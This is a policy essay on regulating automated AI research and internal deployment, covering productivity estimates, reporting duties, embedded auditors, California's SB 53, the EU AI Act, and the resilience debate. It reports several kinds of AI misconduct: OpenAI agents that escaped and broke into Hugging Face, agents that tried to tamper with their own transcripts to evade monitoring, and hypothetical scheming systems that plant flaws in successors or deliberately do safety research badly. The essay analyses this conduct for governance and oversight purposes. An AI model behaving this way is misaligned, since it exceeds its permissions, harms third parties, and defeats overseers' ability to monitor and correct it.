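Converting productivity figures into a rate of progress is harder still, and experts who start from the same number can reach very different conclusions. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. If staff were already four times as productive, Anthropic's estimate would mean they had to become about forty times as productive to double the pace. Redwood guesses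 that about five times would be enough, so a doubling could be much closer than Anthropic's estimate implies.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from another published figure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was no wordier or worse than before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption may not hold, since AI can produce a lot of code that a person would have written in fewer lines.

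Asking the researchers directly also has problems. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for one of its claims about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also said the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. In a separate post on AI use, METR (2026) still recommends surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that are hard to study in other ways, though it notes that they have tended to show larger productivity gains than experiments do.

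METR's November investigation is the best evidence so far because METR combined several methods and had access to internal data. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because METR's figure of 1.9 covers progress from every cause. If AI caused just over half of the extra speed, it alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5 rather than 2. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also published in September, gave an estimate of at least 1.5, according to thezvi.

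Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Either they greatly overestimated their gains, or most of those gains did not make the company's models improve faster. Both are plausible, and in either case a regulator who relied on these reports would have badly overestimated the company's rate of progress.

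### Reporting to governments and the public

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports from developers to governments and independent auditors. Current reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what a company must measure. The reports would address three questions:

- Is an intelligence explosion likely? Companies would report how far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes hold back progress, and how they divide their research spending.
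- Has one begun? This calls for figures on the share of research contributions that AI produces and on the pace of improvements such as more efficient algorithms.
- Are people still in control? Companies would describe how they decide to give AI systems a larger role in research, where those systems influence high-stakes decisions, who oversees them, and what incidents have occurred.

One proposal is that the strictest requirements should probably apply to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some meaningful threshold. Small developers would avoid most of the burden, but a regulator would have to measure that ability to know which companies were covered.

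A common format would make companies comparable and reduce their freedom to choose flattering numbers. Toner and colleagues point out that developers may share information selectively to attract investment. A high automation figure can excite investors even if it worries regulators, and Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market when METR carried out its review.

Strict legal duties to disclose information could also backfire. Some workshop participants with government experience praised frontier developers' willingness to share information informally with agencies, and Toner and colleagues warn that a legal requirement could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. This is a good reason to keep informal channels open but a weaker reason to rely on them, because companies may become less willing to share when they have bad news.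 Toner and colleagues suggest that governments also use invited testimony and voluntary partnerships, such as those with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If that is not enough, they say the US government could use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act to require private disclosure.

A law can also lock in the wrong indicators. This could happen quickly, since the workshop had rated METR's task-length measure both feasible and valuable less than a year before Mythos reached the measure's limit. A law could avoid the problem by setting out the questions a company must answer and letting an agency update the measurements.

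Trade secrets are the most difficult objection because they are also a safety concern. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's report in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious concern for anyone who fears an intelligence explosion. Toner and colleagues offer a partial solution in which the government receives detailed reports in confidence and the public receives more general ones. OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

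Public reports, unlike confidential ones, let independent researchers find mistakes. Redwood and Kwa could challenge Anthropic's account of its own progress only because the company had published some of its numbers.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

A company's own reports are reliable only if it measures well and reports honestly. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before a developer uses a new system internally, or placing embedded auditors inside certain companies. They compare this to how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises banks. An auditor who is there continuously can see unreleased models, question researchers and notice changes that happen between reports.

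Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in people from several organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have. METR's investigation began before Anthropic made this commitment, and McCandlish described the two as separate. It is unclear whether any embedded evaluators have started work at either company.

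METR's investigation gives some idea of what outsiders can learn. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, and METR reached its own conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's summary (available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether redactions had affected important evidence. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

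Giving several evaluators the same access would provide a useful check, because they could disagree with one another even if they had to keep the details confidential. A government could also receive the unredacted version. Bank supervisors routinely work with confidential information, but they have legal authority over the banks, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would have access because Anthropic chose to give it.

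That difference matters most when the findings are inconvenient. After reading the report and Anthropic's safety policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Cotra was able to raise the issue as an outsider, but Anthropic still decided what to do about it.

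Whistleblowers can help when a company hides something from its auditors or has no auditors. Toner and colleagues note that most existing protections concern illegal conduct. An employee who saw research accelerating dangerously might not be protected, because the company might not be breaking any law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) includes protections designed for staff at frontier developers. Such laws are cheap and don't require a regulator to know in advance what to look for. But they produce information only when someone has seen the problem, understood it and decided to take the risk of reporting it, so they can't replace regular measurement.

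None of these tools works on companies outside a government's jurisdiction. Toner and colleagues suggest that the US and its allies consider using their intelligence services to learn about automated research at foreign developers, particularly those that share nothing voluntarily.

### Evidence about everyday use

A government that expects AI to transform society through ordinary work can learn much more from public sources. Companies announce products, statistical agencies survey firms, and revenue shows how much customers will pay. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. This is good evidence that people find their models useful, but it is less clear whether revenue is growing because the models are better or because more people are adopting AI. Epoch AI notes that the distinction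 matters for forecasts, because growth from adoption slows after a few years, while growth from new capabilities can last as long as the models keep improving.

Outsiders also can't tell from revenue what customers do with a model. Anthropic's *Economic Research* describes the company's Economic Index, which uses a privacy-preserving method to analyse conversations with Claude and businesses' use of its models. The index tracks the complexity of tasks, the skill they require, their purpose, how independently the AI works and whether it succeeds. This is much more detailed than revenue data, but it covers only one company's customers. Conversations also usually end before the work has consequences, so one may show that Claude drafted a contract but not that a court later refused to enforce it.

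The largest gaps in the evidence concern misuse and failure. A developer may be unable to recognise misuse, such as writing phishing emails, from the requests alone, and a hospital or bank whose AI system makes a serious mistake may prefer not to disclose it. The evidence is spread across thousands of organisations, and each sees only its own part. Embedding auditors at OpenAI would do little to close these gaps. A labour ministry or consumer regulator would gain more from incident reports in a common format, combined with developers' data on how people misuse their models.

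Some evidence would be useful under both accounts. Toner and colleagues point out that ordinary companies' hiring patterns, and the size of the tasks these companies give to AI, could offer indirect clues about automation at the developers. To learn how easily skill at AI research carries over to other fields, they would also track whether models need less data to learn new tasks, whether training in simulation works in the real world, and whether developers can automate the collection of real-world data. If all three improved quickly, a government could expect only a short delay between an acceleration inside the developers and its effects on everyone else.

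## Rules for AI that developers use internally

Information about automated research helps only if someone has a duty to act on it, and the law usually creates such duties when a product reaches customers. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, grew out of product-safety law and regulates general-purpose AI models once a company places them "on the market". A developer that keeps a system for its own staff may never sell it, so a company could use the most capable AI system in the world internally without the rules for public chatbots applying to it.

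So far, developers have mostly released the models they use internally, but after a delay. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Rules that apply at release therefore cover most models eventually, but only after developers have used those models internally.

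In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect developers to keep more systems for internal use. A system that can do the work of a developer's own researchers may be worth more to the company as a researcher than as a product, and withholding it keeps rivals from using it. Erdil and Barnett's economic argument suggests the opposite, because a company that wants to profit from AI would sell it to every employer. How many systems remain internal therefore depends partly on which account is right.

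### Who gets access, and to do what

A developer might let everyone at the company use a new system, perhaps including contractors, or limit it to certain teams or a handful of leaders. Stix and colleagues argue that restricting access means fewer people can misuse the system, but also that fewer know what it can do and might object. Other AI systems may use it too, possibly without any human users.

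Staff can also delegate different amounts of work to the system. Someone might ask it for help with a query, give it part of a project and use the results, or let it run the project and make the decisions. At the extreme, it would replace whole teams. A system with more responsibility needs broader permissions. To do AI research, it may need to read the company's code, write new code and deploy it without human approval. Some of that code could train the system's successor or run the tools meant to monitor it.

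Stix and colleagues suspect that developers protect internal systems less carefully than public ones. A company that releases an unsafe product risks its reputation, but that risk is smaller for tools its own staff use. Safeguards can also make a model less useful, and researchers sometimes work with versions that never refuse a request. Stix and colleagues concede that their view was largely inference in April 2025, because companies published so little. The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's automated monitor checks its agents' actions in advance, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

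Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming system that did AI research could plant flaws in its successors or deliberately do safety research badly. Scheming is also a main subject of their organisation's technical work, according to Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*. This may help explain why they give it more attention than theft or misuse by employees, which they mostly leave out of their scope.

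### A board with the power to refuse

Most large developers already have a frontier safety policy, which commits the company to safety measures once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Stix and colleagues want these policies to cover systems that only staff use. Under their proposal, a new Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test a system before anyone used it and report the results. A new Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would decide whether the company could use the system, who would have access and for what purpose. The board could later review how people were using it, audit permissions after a near miss and call in outside experts.

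It makes sense to separate the people who test a system from the board that decides whether to use it, since the testers work for a company that wants to use it. But the board would also need protection from the company. Stix and colleagues suggest staffing it with independent experts or, when a system becomes a matter of national security, with government officials. They acknowledge that an outside board may fail if others can overrule or disband it, and cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

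Governments would also receive test results, usage policies and descriptions of new systems before staff started using them. Officials could veto some high-stakes decisions and would draw up emergency plans with the companies. In return, a developer might get secure energy supplies, help protecting its data centres or faster permits. These benefits would give companies a reason to cooperate, but providing them would also give the government an interest in the project's success, which could make officials reluctant to use their veto.

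### What California requires

California put part of this programme into law with SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties. This definition excludes internal use, but the act includes separate duties that cover it.

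The main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company handles such risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, and how it reviews its safety measures before using a model "extensively" internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential.

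This duty is real but depends on a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so a developer could automate nearly all of its research and have little to report if it judged that none of these harms was foreseeable. The developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need one.

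The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of the law's incident rules. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack appears to count only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The provision that fits best covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, since Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Even then, the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

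Several amendments narrowed the law. According to a summary from the California State Assembly, one made some types of incident count only if they cause harm, and another removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Legislators also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the strictest duties, and far less for OpenAI or Anthropic, so the law relies mainly on companies' concern for their reputations.

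New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Chan and colleagues' criticism of current reporting laws applies to both the RAISE Act and SB 53, so regulators will not necessarily learn from a second state law how much research a developer has automated.

### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The AI Act is unclear on whether it covers internal deployment. Pistillo argues that it generally does, based on Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope.

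His best argument is that the article covers companies that put AI systems "into service" in the EU, a phrase the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If an American developer gave a new coding agent to its staff in Paris, that would seem to qualify. The article also covers any organisation in the EU that uses an AI system, with no exception for the organisation that built it. And it covers foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output. A research agent that ran only in California could therefore come under the Act if the developer's staff in the EU used its results.

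Pistillo also considers whether internal use might count as placing a system on the market, since a company can use its own product in the course of business. He doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the phrase.

These arguments concern AI systems, such as a complete coding agent. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model inside that agent, begin only when the developer places the model on the market. To apply these duties to models used internally, Pistillo relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the Act. Under the recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.

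But the same recital exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exception, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote, is a serious obstacle to his reading. A regulator could reply that an agent that helps build the next commercial model is essential to that product. This reply would be much weaker if the developer had stopped selling its best models, the case that worries Apollo most.

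Another objection is that Article 2(6) exempts AI made and used solely for "scientific research and development", which might include AI systems that do AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower, because a general coding agent isn't used solely for research and the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. To draw that line, he borrows from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled experiments from work to develop a product or scale up its production. Under this approach, training a deliberately flawed model to study its behaviour would be scientific research, while finding ways to use the chips that train commercial models more efficiently would be product research.

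He admits the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and a general discovery about how models learn could end up in the next product. A developer that wanted the exemption could probably describe much of its work as science.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service. Pistillo reads this as exempting work on a new model but not the AI tools used to do that work. If an agent were training its successor, the Act would cover the agent, which is already in use, but not yet the successor. His reading of all these provisions is plausible and fits the text better than a blanket exemption for internal use would. But Pistillo also co-wrote Apollo's report, so the two works don't independently support each other.

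The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models deals with automated research more directly, listing the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk. Developers that sign the code must therefore test for this ability. They must also report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to use AI to improve that model over the next six months. They may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. These commitments begin before release but apply only to models that the AI Act covers, so the EU could learn how a developer had used a commercial model in its research without learning about a better model that the developer had kept for internal use.

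### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all included automated AI research in their safety policies. Pistillo quotes the versions in force in 2025:

| Company | AI research thresholds in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely; a further threshold covers a "dramatic acceleration" in progress |
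| OpenAI | A model can speed up AI research, including work that makes the model itself more capable |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress speeds up substantially compared with the past; a further threshold covers a model that can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost |

Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger security and safety measures that the company chose in advance. OpenAI's policy explicitly covers important agents that only its staff use. Developers also test the research ability of the models they sell, but their internal systems do the research, so a policy that covered only public models would miss the best evidence.

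Some of these thresholds concern what a model can do, and others concern how fast AI is progressing. A company can test a model's abilities before using it, but it can confirm faster progress only after the acceleration has begun. Ability tests can also miss a speed-up, because thousands of agents that cannot replace a junior researcher may still speed up research considerably. A policy therefore needs both kinds of threshold, and someone other than the company's management should judge whether the company has crossed them. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, but Anthropic still made the decision itself.

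In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that the public may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead. But the change removes the commitment to pause when no company has a large lead, which is when competition is fiercest.

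SB 53 would not have prevented the change. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so breaking a commitment in it can be illegal. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, and the developer can weaken its commitments as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more demanding rule, under which developers would have to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Apollo had recommended one before each internal deployment. OpenAI's proposal would apply earlier, and it would put the burden on the developer to show that continuing was safe, rather than on an inspector to show that the model was dangerous. The requirement would provide little protection, however, if the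 people who wrote the safety case could also approve it.

### Competition and slow laws

Anthropic's rewrite supports the objection that companies cannot police themselves while they are racing. A developer that waits for its board to approve each new system loses time to rivals that don't, and it loses more if the system would have sped up research. Most of Apollo's programme depends on companies accepting that delay. Stix and colleagues say they addressed companies because their report's scope was limited, and that governments may need to intervene later.

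A law that binds every developer in a country removes much of the disadvantage at home, though foreign rivals would remain. But laws can fall behind the technology. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast. If it did, about two and a half years of progress at today's pace would occur between two quarterly summaries in California. SB 53 also identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them. An intelligence explosion driven by better software would let developers do more with the same computing power, so a very capable model could eventually fall below the threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, but it cannot make them.

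Neither problem justifies relying on company policies alone. The legislature could set a minimum standard for every company's framework and leave the tests to an agency that can update them. For example, the law could bar developers from using a new system for AI research until people outside the research team have tested it and someone with the power to refuse has approved it. Developers could still improve their own methods as fast as they liked, but they could not drop the testing or approval in response to a rival.

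Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making continued development conditional on adequate safety measures, wider consultation or limits on how fast capabilities grow. They warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing down every developer except a favoured one. Embedded auditors would make such abuse harder because they could see whether officials treated similar systems in the same way, but only if they were free to report on the government as well as the company.

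### If ordinary use matters more

If the deployment-centric account is right and no intelligence explosion is coming, rules for internal use lose their most urgent purpose. They would still guard against theft, misuse by employees and incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

Developers also use agents earlier and more heavily than most companies, so a bank or hospital that plans to give similar agents access to its systems can learn from the developers' failures. Very little information about those failures reaches banks and hospitals now. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report would be more useful if the law also covered near misses, since these are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

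Requiring a board to approve every internal system would be harder to justify, and a government veto would be harder still. Waiting for the board would reduce the developer's sales and delay better products for its customers, while the danger the board was meant to guard against would grow slowly enough for ordinary security work to keep up.

A regulator that accepted the deployment-centric account would therefore have little reason to write special rules for developers. It could require every organisation to limit what its agents may do, record what they do and name a person responsible for the results, with stricter duties where an agent could do more damage. Developers would then be subject to the same rules as other users of AI, which is close to how Pistillo reads Article 2(1).

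## Resilience and regulation where AI is used

Rules that bind everyone who uses AI, including developers, are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want from governments. The last part of their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes policies aimed mainly at resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and keep functioning through a shock from any source. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities. Examples include export controls on chips, licences for building powerful models and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

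Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from Marchant and Stevens a list of four ways to govern a new technology: analysing the risks in advance, taking precautions, holding people liable for harm and building resilience. They think the first two suit AI badly, because the risks are so hard to work out before people start using a system. Liability suits it better, though courts may be unable to establish what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Resilience means preparing early for harm that nobody can predict in detail.

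### Control at the lowest level

The essay lists five groups that can control an AI system. From most to least centralised, they are governments, model developers, application developers, deployers (the organisations that put a system to work) and end users. Nonproliferation policies give control to governments and model developers where possible, while resilience policies usually leave it with deployers and end users.

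One reason is that the people closest to a use of AI know the most about it. For a chatbot to judge whether a request is malicious, its developer might have to give it the user's web search history. The chatbot would then hold private data it doesn't need for the task, and any leak or malfunction would do more damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose removing knowledge that has both good and bad uses from models, and stopping other companies from fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular job).

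Deployers can control AI systems without having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of approval to fail, because the person either approves actions without scrutiny or slows the firm so much that it loses to a less careful rival. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unusually, and designs that let people undo what the system did.

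Relying on deployers to control AI systems works well when they would suffer from a failure themselves. A bank, for example, has a strong reason to restrain an agent that could send its money to the wrong account. This approach works less well when a failure would harm outsiders instead. Deployers also often have little expertise, and a rural hospital can't examine a model as thoroughly as the model's developer can. Regulators would therefore have to give deployers an incentive to be careful, and many deployers would also need public money to control their systems competently.

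### What governments would have to do

The programme includes substantial regulation of companies. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators all cut corners on safety when other people bore the costs of accidents. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulation with ending this by making companies bear those costs. Their modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped decide which companies succeeded, although there are too few cases to prove it.

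Narayanan and Kapoor would leave most oversight of AI use to the regulators of each sector. Aviation authorities already hold AI to the same safety standards as other equipment. After automated trading apparently contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor object to laws that label a whole field, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk, because an insurer might use one AI tool to read scanned forms and another to reject claims, and only the second needs close supervision.

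For biosecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), recommends better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking who has access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI to find gaps before attackers do. These measures would also work against an attacker who didn't use AI. But any supplier that doesn't screen its orders weakens the defence, because an attacker needs only one.

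Narayanan and Kapoor warn against holding model developers liable for every use of a general-purpose model, since developers can't foresee them all. That defence doesn't protect a developer that runs the system itself, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worry that investigators who talk about "rogue" agents will overlook the managers who made the decisions and the environment in which the agents ran. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want people and organisations to stay responsible for what their tools do.

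The programme also includes mandatory reporting of harmful incidents. The existing AI Incident Database relies on news stories, so it covers only incidents that journalists notice. But even under mandatory reporting, companies can report only the incidents they detect. In the Hugging Face case, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the agents escaped between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI reportedly didn't know until Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July. That the victim raised the alarm is a good argument for helping potential victims monitor their own systems.

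### Helping people use AI well

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to speed up beneficial adoption. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new technology through their economies, and that these differences strongly affect their growth and power. If the benefits of AI depend on diffusion, governments need to promote it as well as prevent harm.

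Regulation can help people adopt new technology. The US ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. When the Federal Aviation Administration set rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly because operators knew what the law allowed. Governments can also pay for things that become more useful as automation spreads, such as worker training, open public data and a reliable electricity grid.

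Public agencies have to adopt AI carefully themselves. New York City moved too fast and released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. If agencies move too slowly, people ask commercial chatbots about their taxes and welfare benefits anyway, and nobody in government is accountable for the answers.

### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation because they think it would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile. Many organisations already publish the code, data and training methods behind capable models, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of using that knowledge. Governments would eventually have to monitor many small data centres instead of a few enormous ones, and criminals would ignore the licensing rules. If society relied on a few guarded models, a single leak could undo the policy.

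The claim about knowledge holds better for established methods than for the newest ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself mentions signs that the industry is becoming less open, and Anthropic has since redacted its explanation of what was speeding up its research. If AI agents discover the next important methods inside one developer, outsiders may not learn them for some time.

Falling costs make a given level of AI ability cheaper, but the frontier can stay expensive because the leading developers can spend the savings on better models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state or a rich organisation can afford even a state-of-the-art model, but most terrorists and criminals are neither. How much this matters depends on the harm. If a certain level of ability is enough to help someone make a pathogen, that level will eventually become cheap, however far ahead the frontier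 is by then. In cybersecurity, an attacker's chances depend more on what the defenders have, so a lead can remain valuable while it lasts.

In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. They offer no measurement, and they treat open-weight models and paid access to models on a developer's own servers as similar. The two are very different for a defender, because a developer can monitor a customer's requests and close the account, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. A gap of a few months would also matter much more if research accelerated.

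The argument about intrusive enforcement is more convincing against a permanent ban than against a delay. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this distinction. They call chip export controls a modest intervention and think testing before release could give defenders useful time if done well.

The point about fragility applies to any society that relies heavily on a few models. When many products use the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers can study the models for safety, and market concentration increases. But a government can guard a dangerous model and strengthen hospitals at the same time, so this is a reason not to depend on nonproliferation alone. Some caution is also reasonable because a government can lift a restriction later, whereas a public release of weights is permanent.

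The programme assumes that defenders will adopt new tools quickly, which is in tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument that organisations change slowly. That argument also applies to defenders such as a hospital's security department. Attackers don't face the same delay, as the 2026 essay concedes. If diffusion is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, attackers could have better tools than defenders for a long time, and shortening that period would take deliberate effort.

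### Thompson's challenge

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their economic argument but doubts the safety argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised the original essay and agreed that the economy still looked normal three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Growth was average, US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He then asked what would happen if the normal-technology view was wrong. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." AI that improved itself could quickly acquire terrifying capabilities, and the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage.

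Kapoor and Narayanan published their reply to Thompson in May 2026. By their account, he argues that AI is abnormal because dangerous abilities emerge that even its developers didn't expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation, including limits on what companies may sell. They acknowledge that he is vague about the measures, so much of their reply is about what they think such a policy would require.

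They judge an intervention to be more extraordinary if it acts on harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. The more of these features it has, the better its justification should be.

Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show what extraordinary control takes. Limiting their spread has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. These limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is very hard to avoid. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. Advanced chips come closest, but controlling chip exports does little to limit the spread of a finished model once someone publishes it.

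They also worry that the powers would keep growing. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. This history is a good reason to be wary of broad bans on information, but it is less relevant to a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it.

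The reply also leaves Thompson's point about unexpected abilities partly unanswered. General preparations, such as backups and spare hospital capacity, help against surprises, but a laboratory can't screen for a danger that nobody has thought of. The second of the three features also looks different since the July break-in. Restricting OpenAI because a criminal might misuse its model puts the burden on someone other than the criminal, whereas restricting how OpenAI runs its own agents puts it on the organisation whose agents did the damage. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, the latter would therefore be a more ordinary kind of regulation.

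Kapoor and Narayanan blame the lack of government investment in resilience on the way American government works. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to get information quickly to thousands of schools, hospitals and companies. Veto points and procedures added over decades have made all of that difficult. A restriction on AI companies, by contrast, needs only the president, who could invoke the Defense Production Act. It is also morally satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Even widely supported measures, such as transparency rules, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action when they wrote.

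This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their case. A government too disorganised to build resilience this year may be just as disorganised when the next dangerous model arrives. They would rather repair ordinary policymaking than work around it, and they warn that governments that fail to repair it may be forced into cruder, less effective restrictions. For a government that can't repair it in time, a temporary restriction might still be better than nothing.

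### Automated research and the 2026 incidents

All of this assumes that AI systems won't become far more capable than people using AI. The AI Futures Project expects that assumption to fail within two to ten years, once AI enters a loop of self-improvement. Safeguards that rely on AI being unable to do certain things would then be useless.

Narayanan accepts that self-improvement could overturn his framework, but in his AI as Normal Technology keynote of July 2026 he said he wasn't "losing sleep over it", mainly because "self-improvement" covers very different achievements. A company might have a model suggest thousands of small changes to its own design and keep those that test well, which he considers a grander version of an old technique. Or the company might use AI to replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He expects the first to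 bring gains in speed and efficiency, where success is easy to check, and thinks the second is a long way off.

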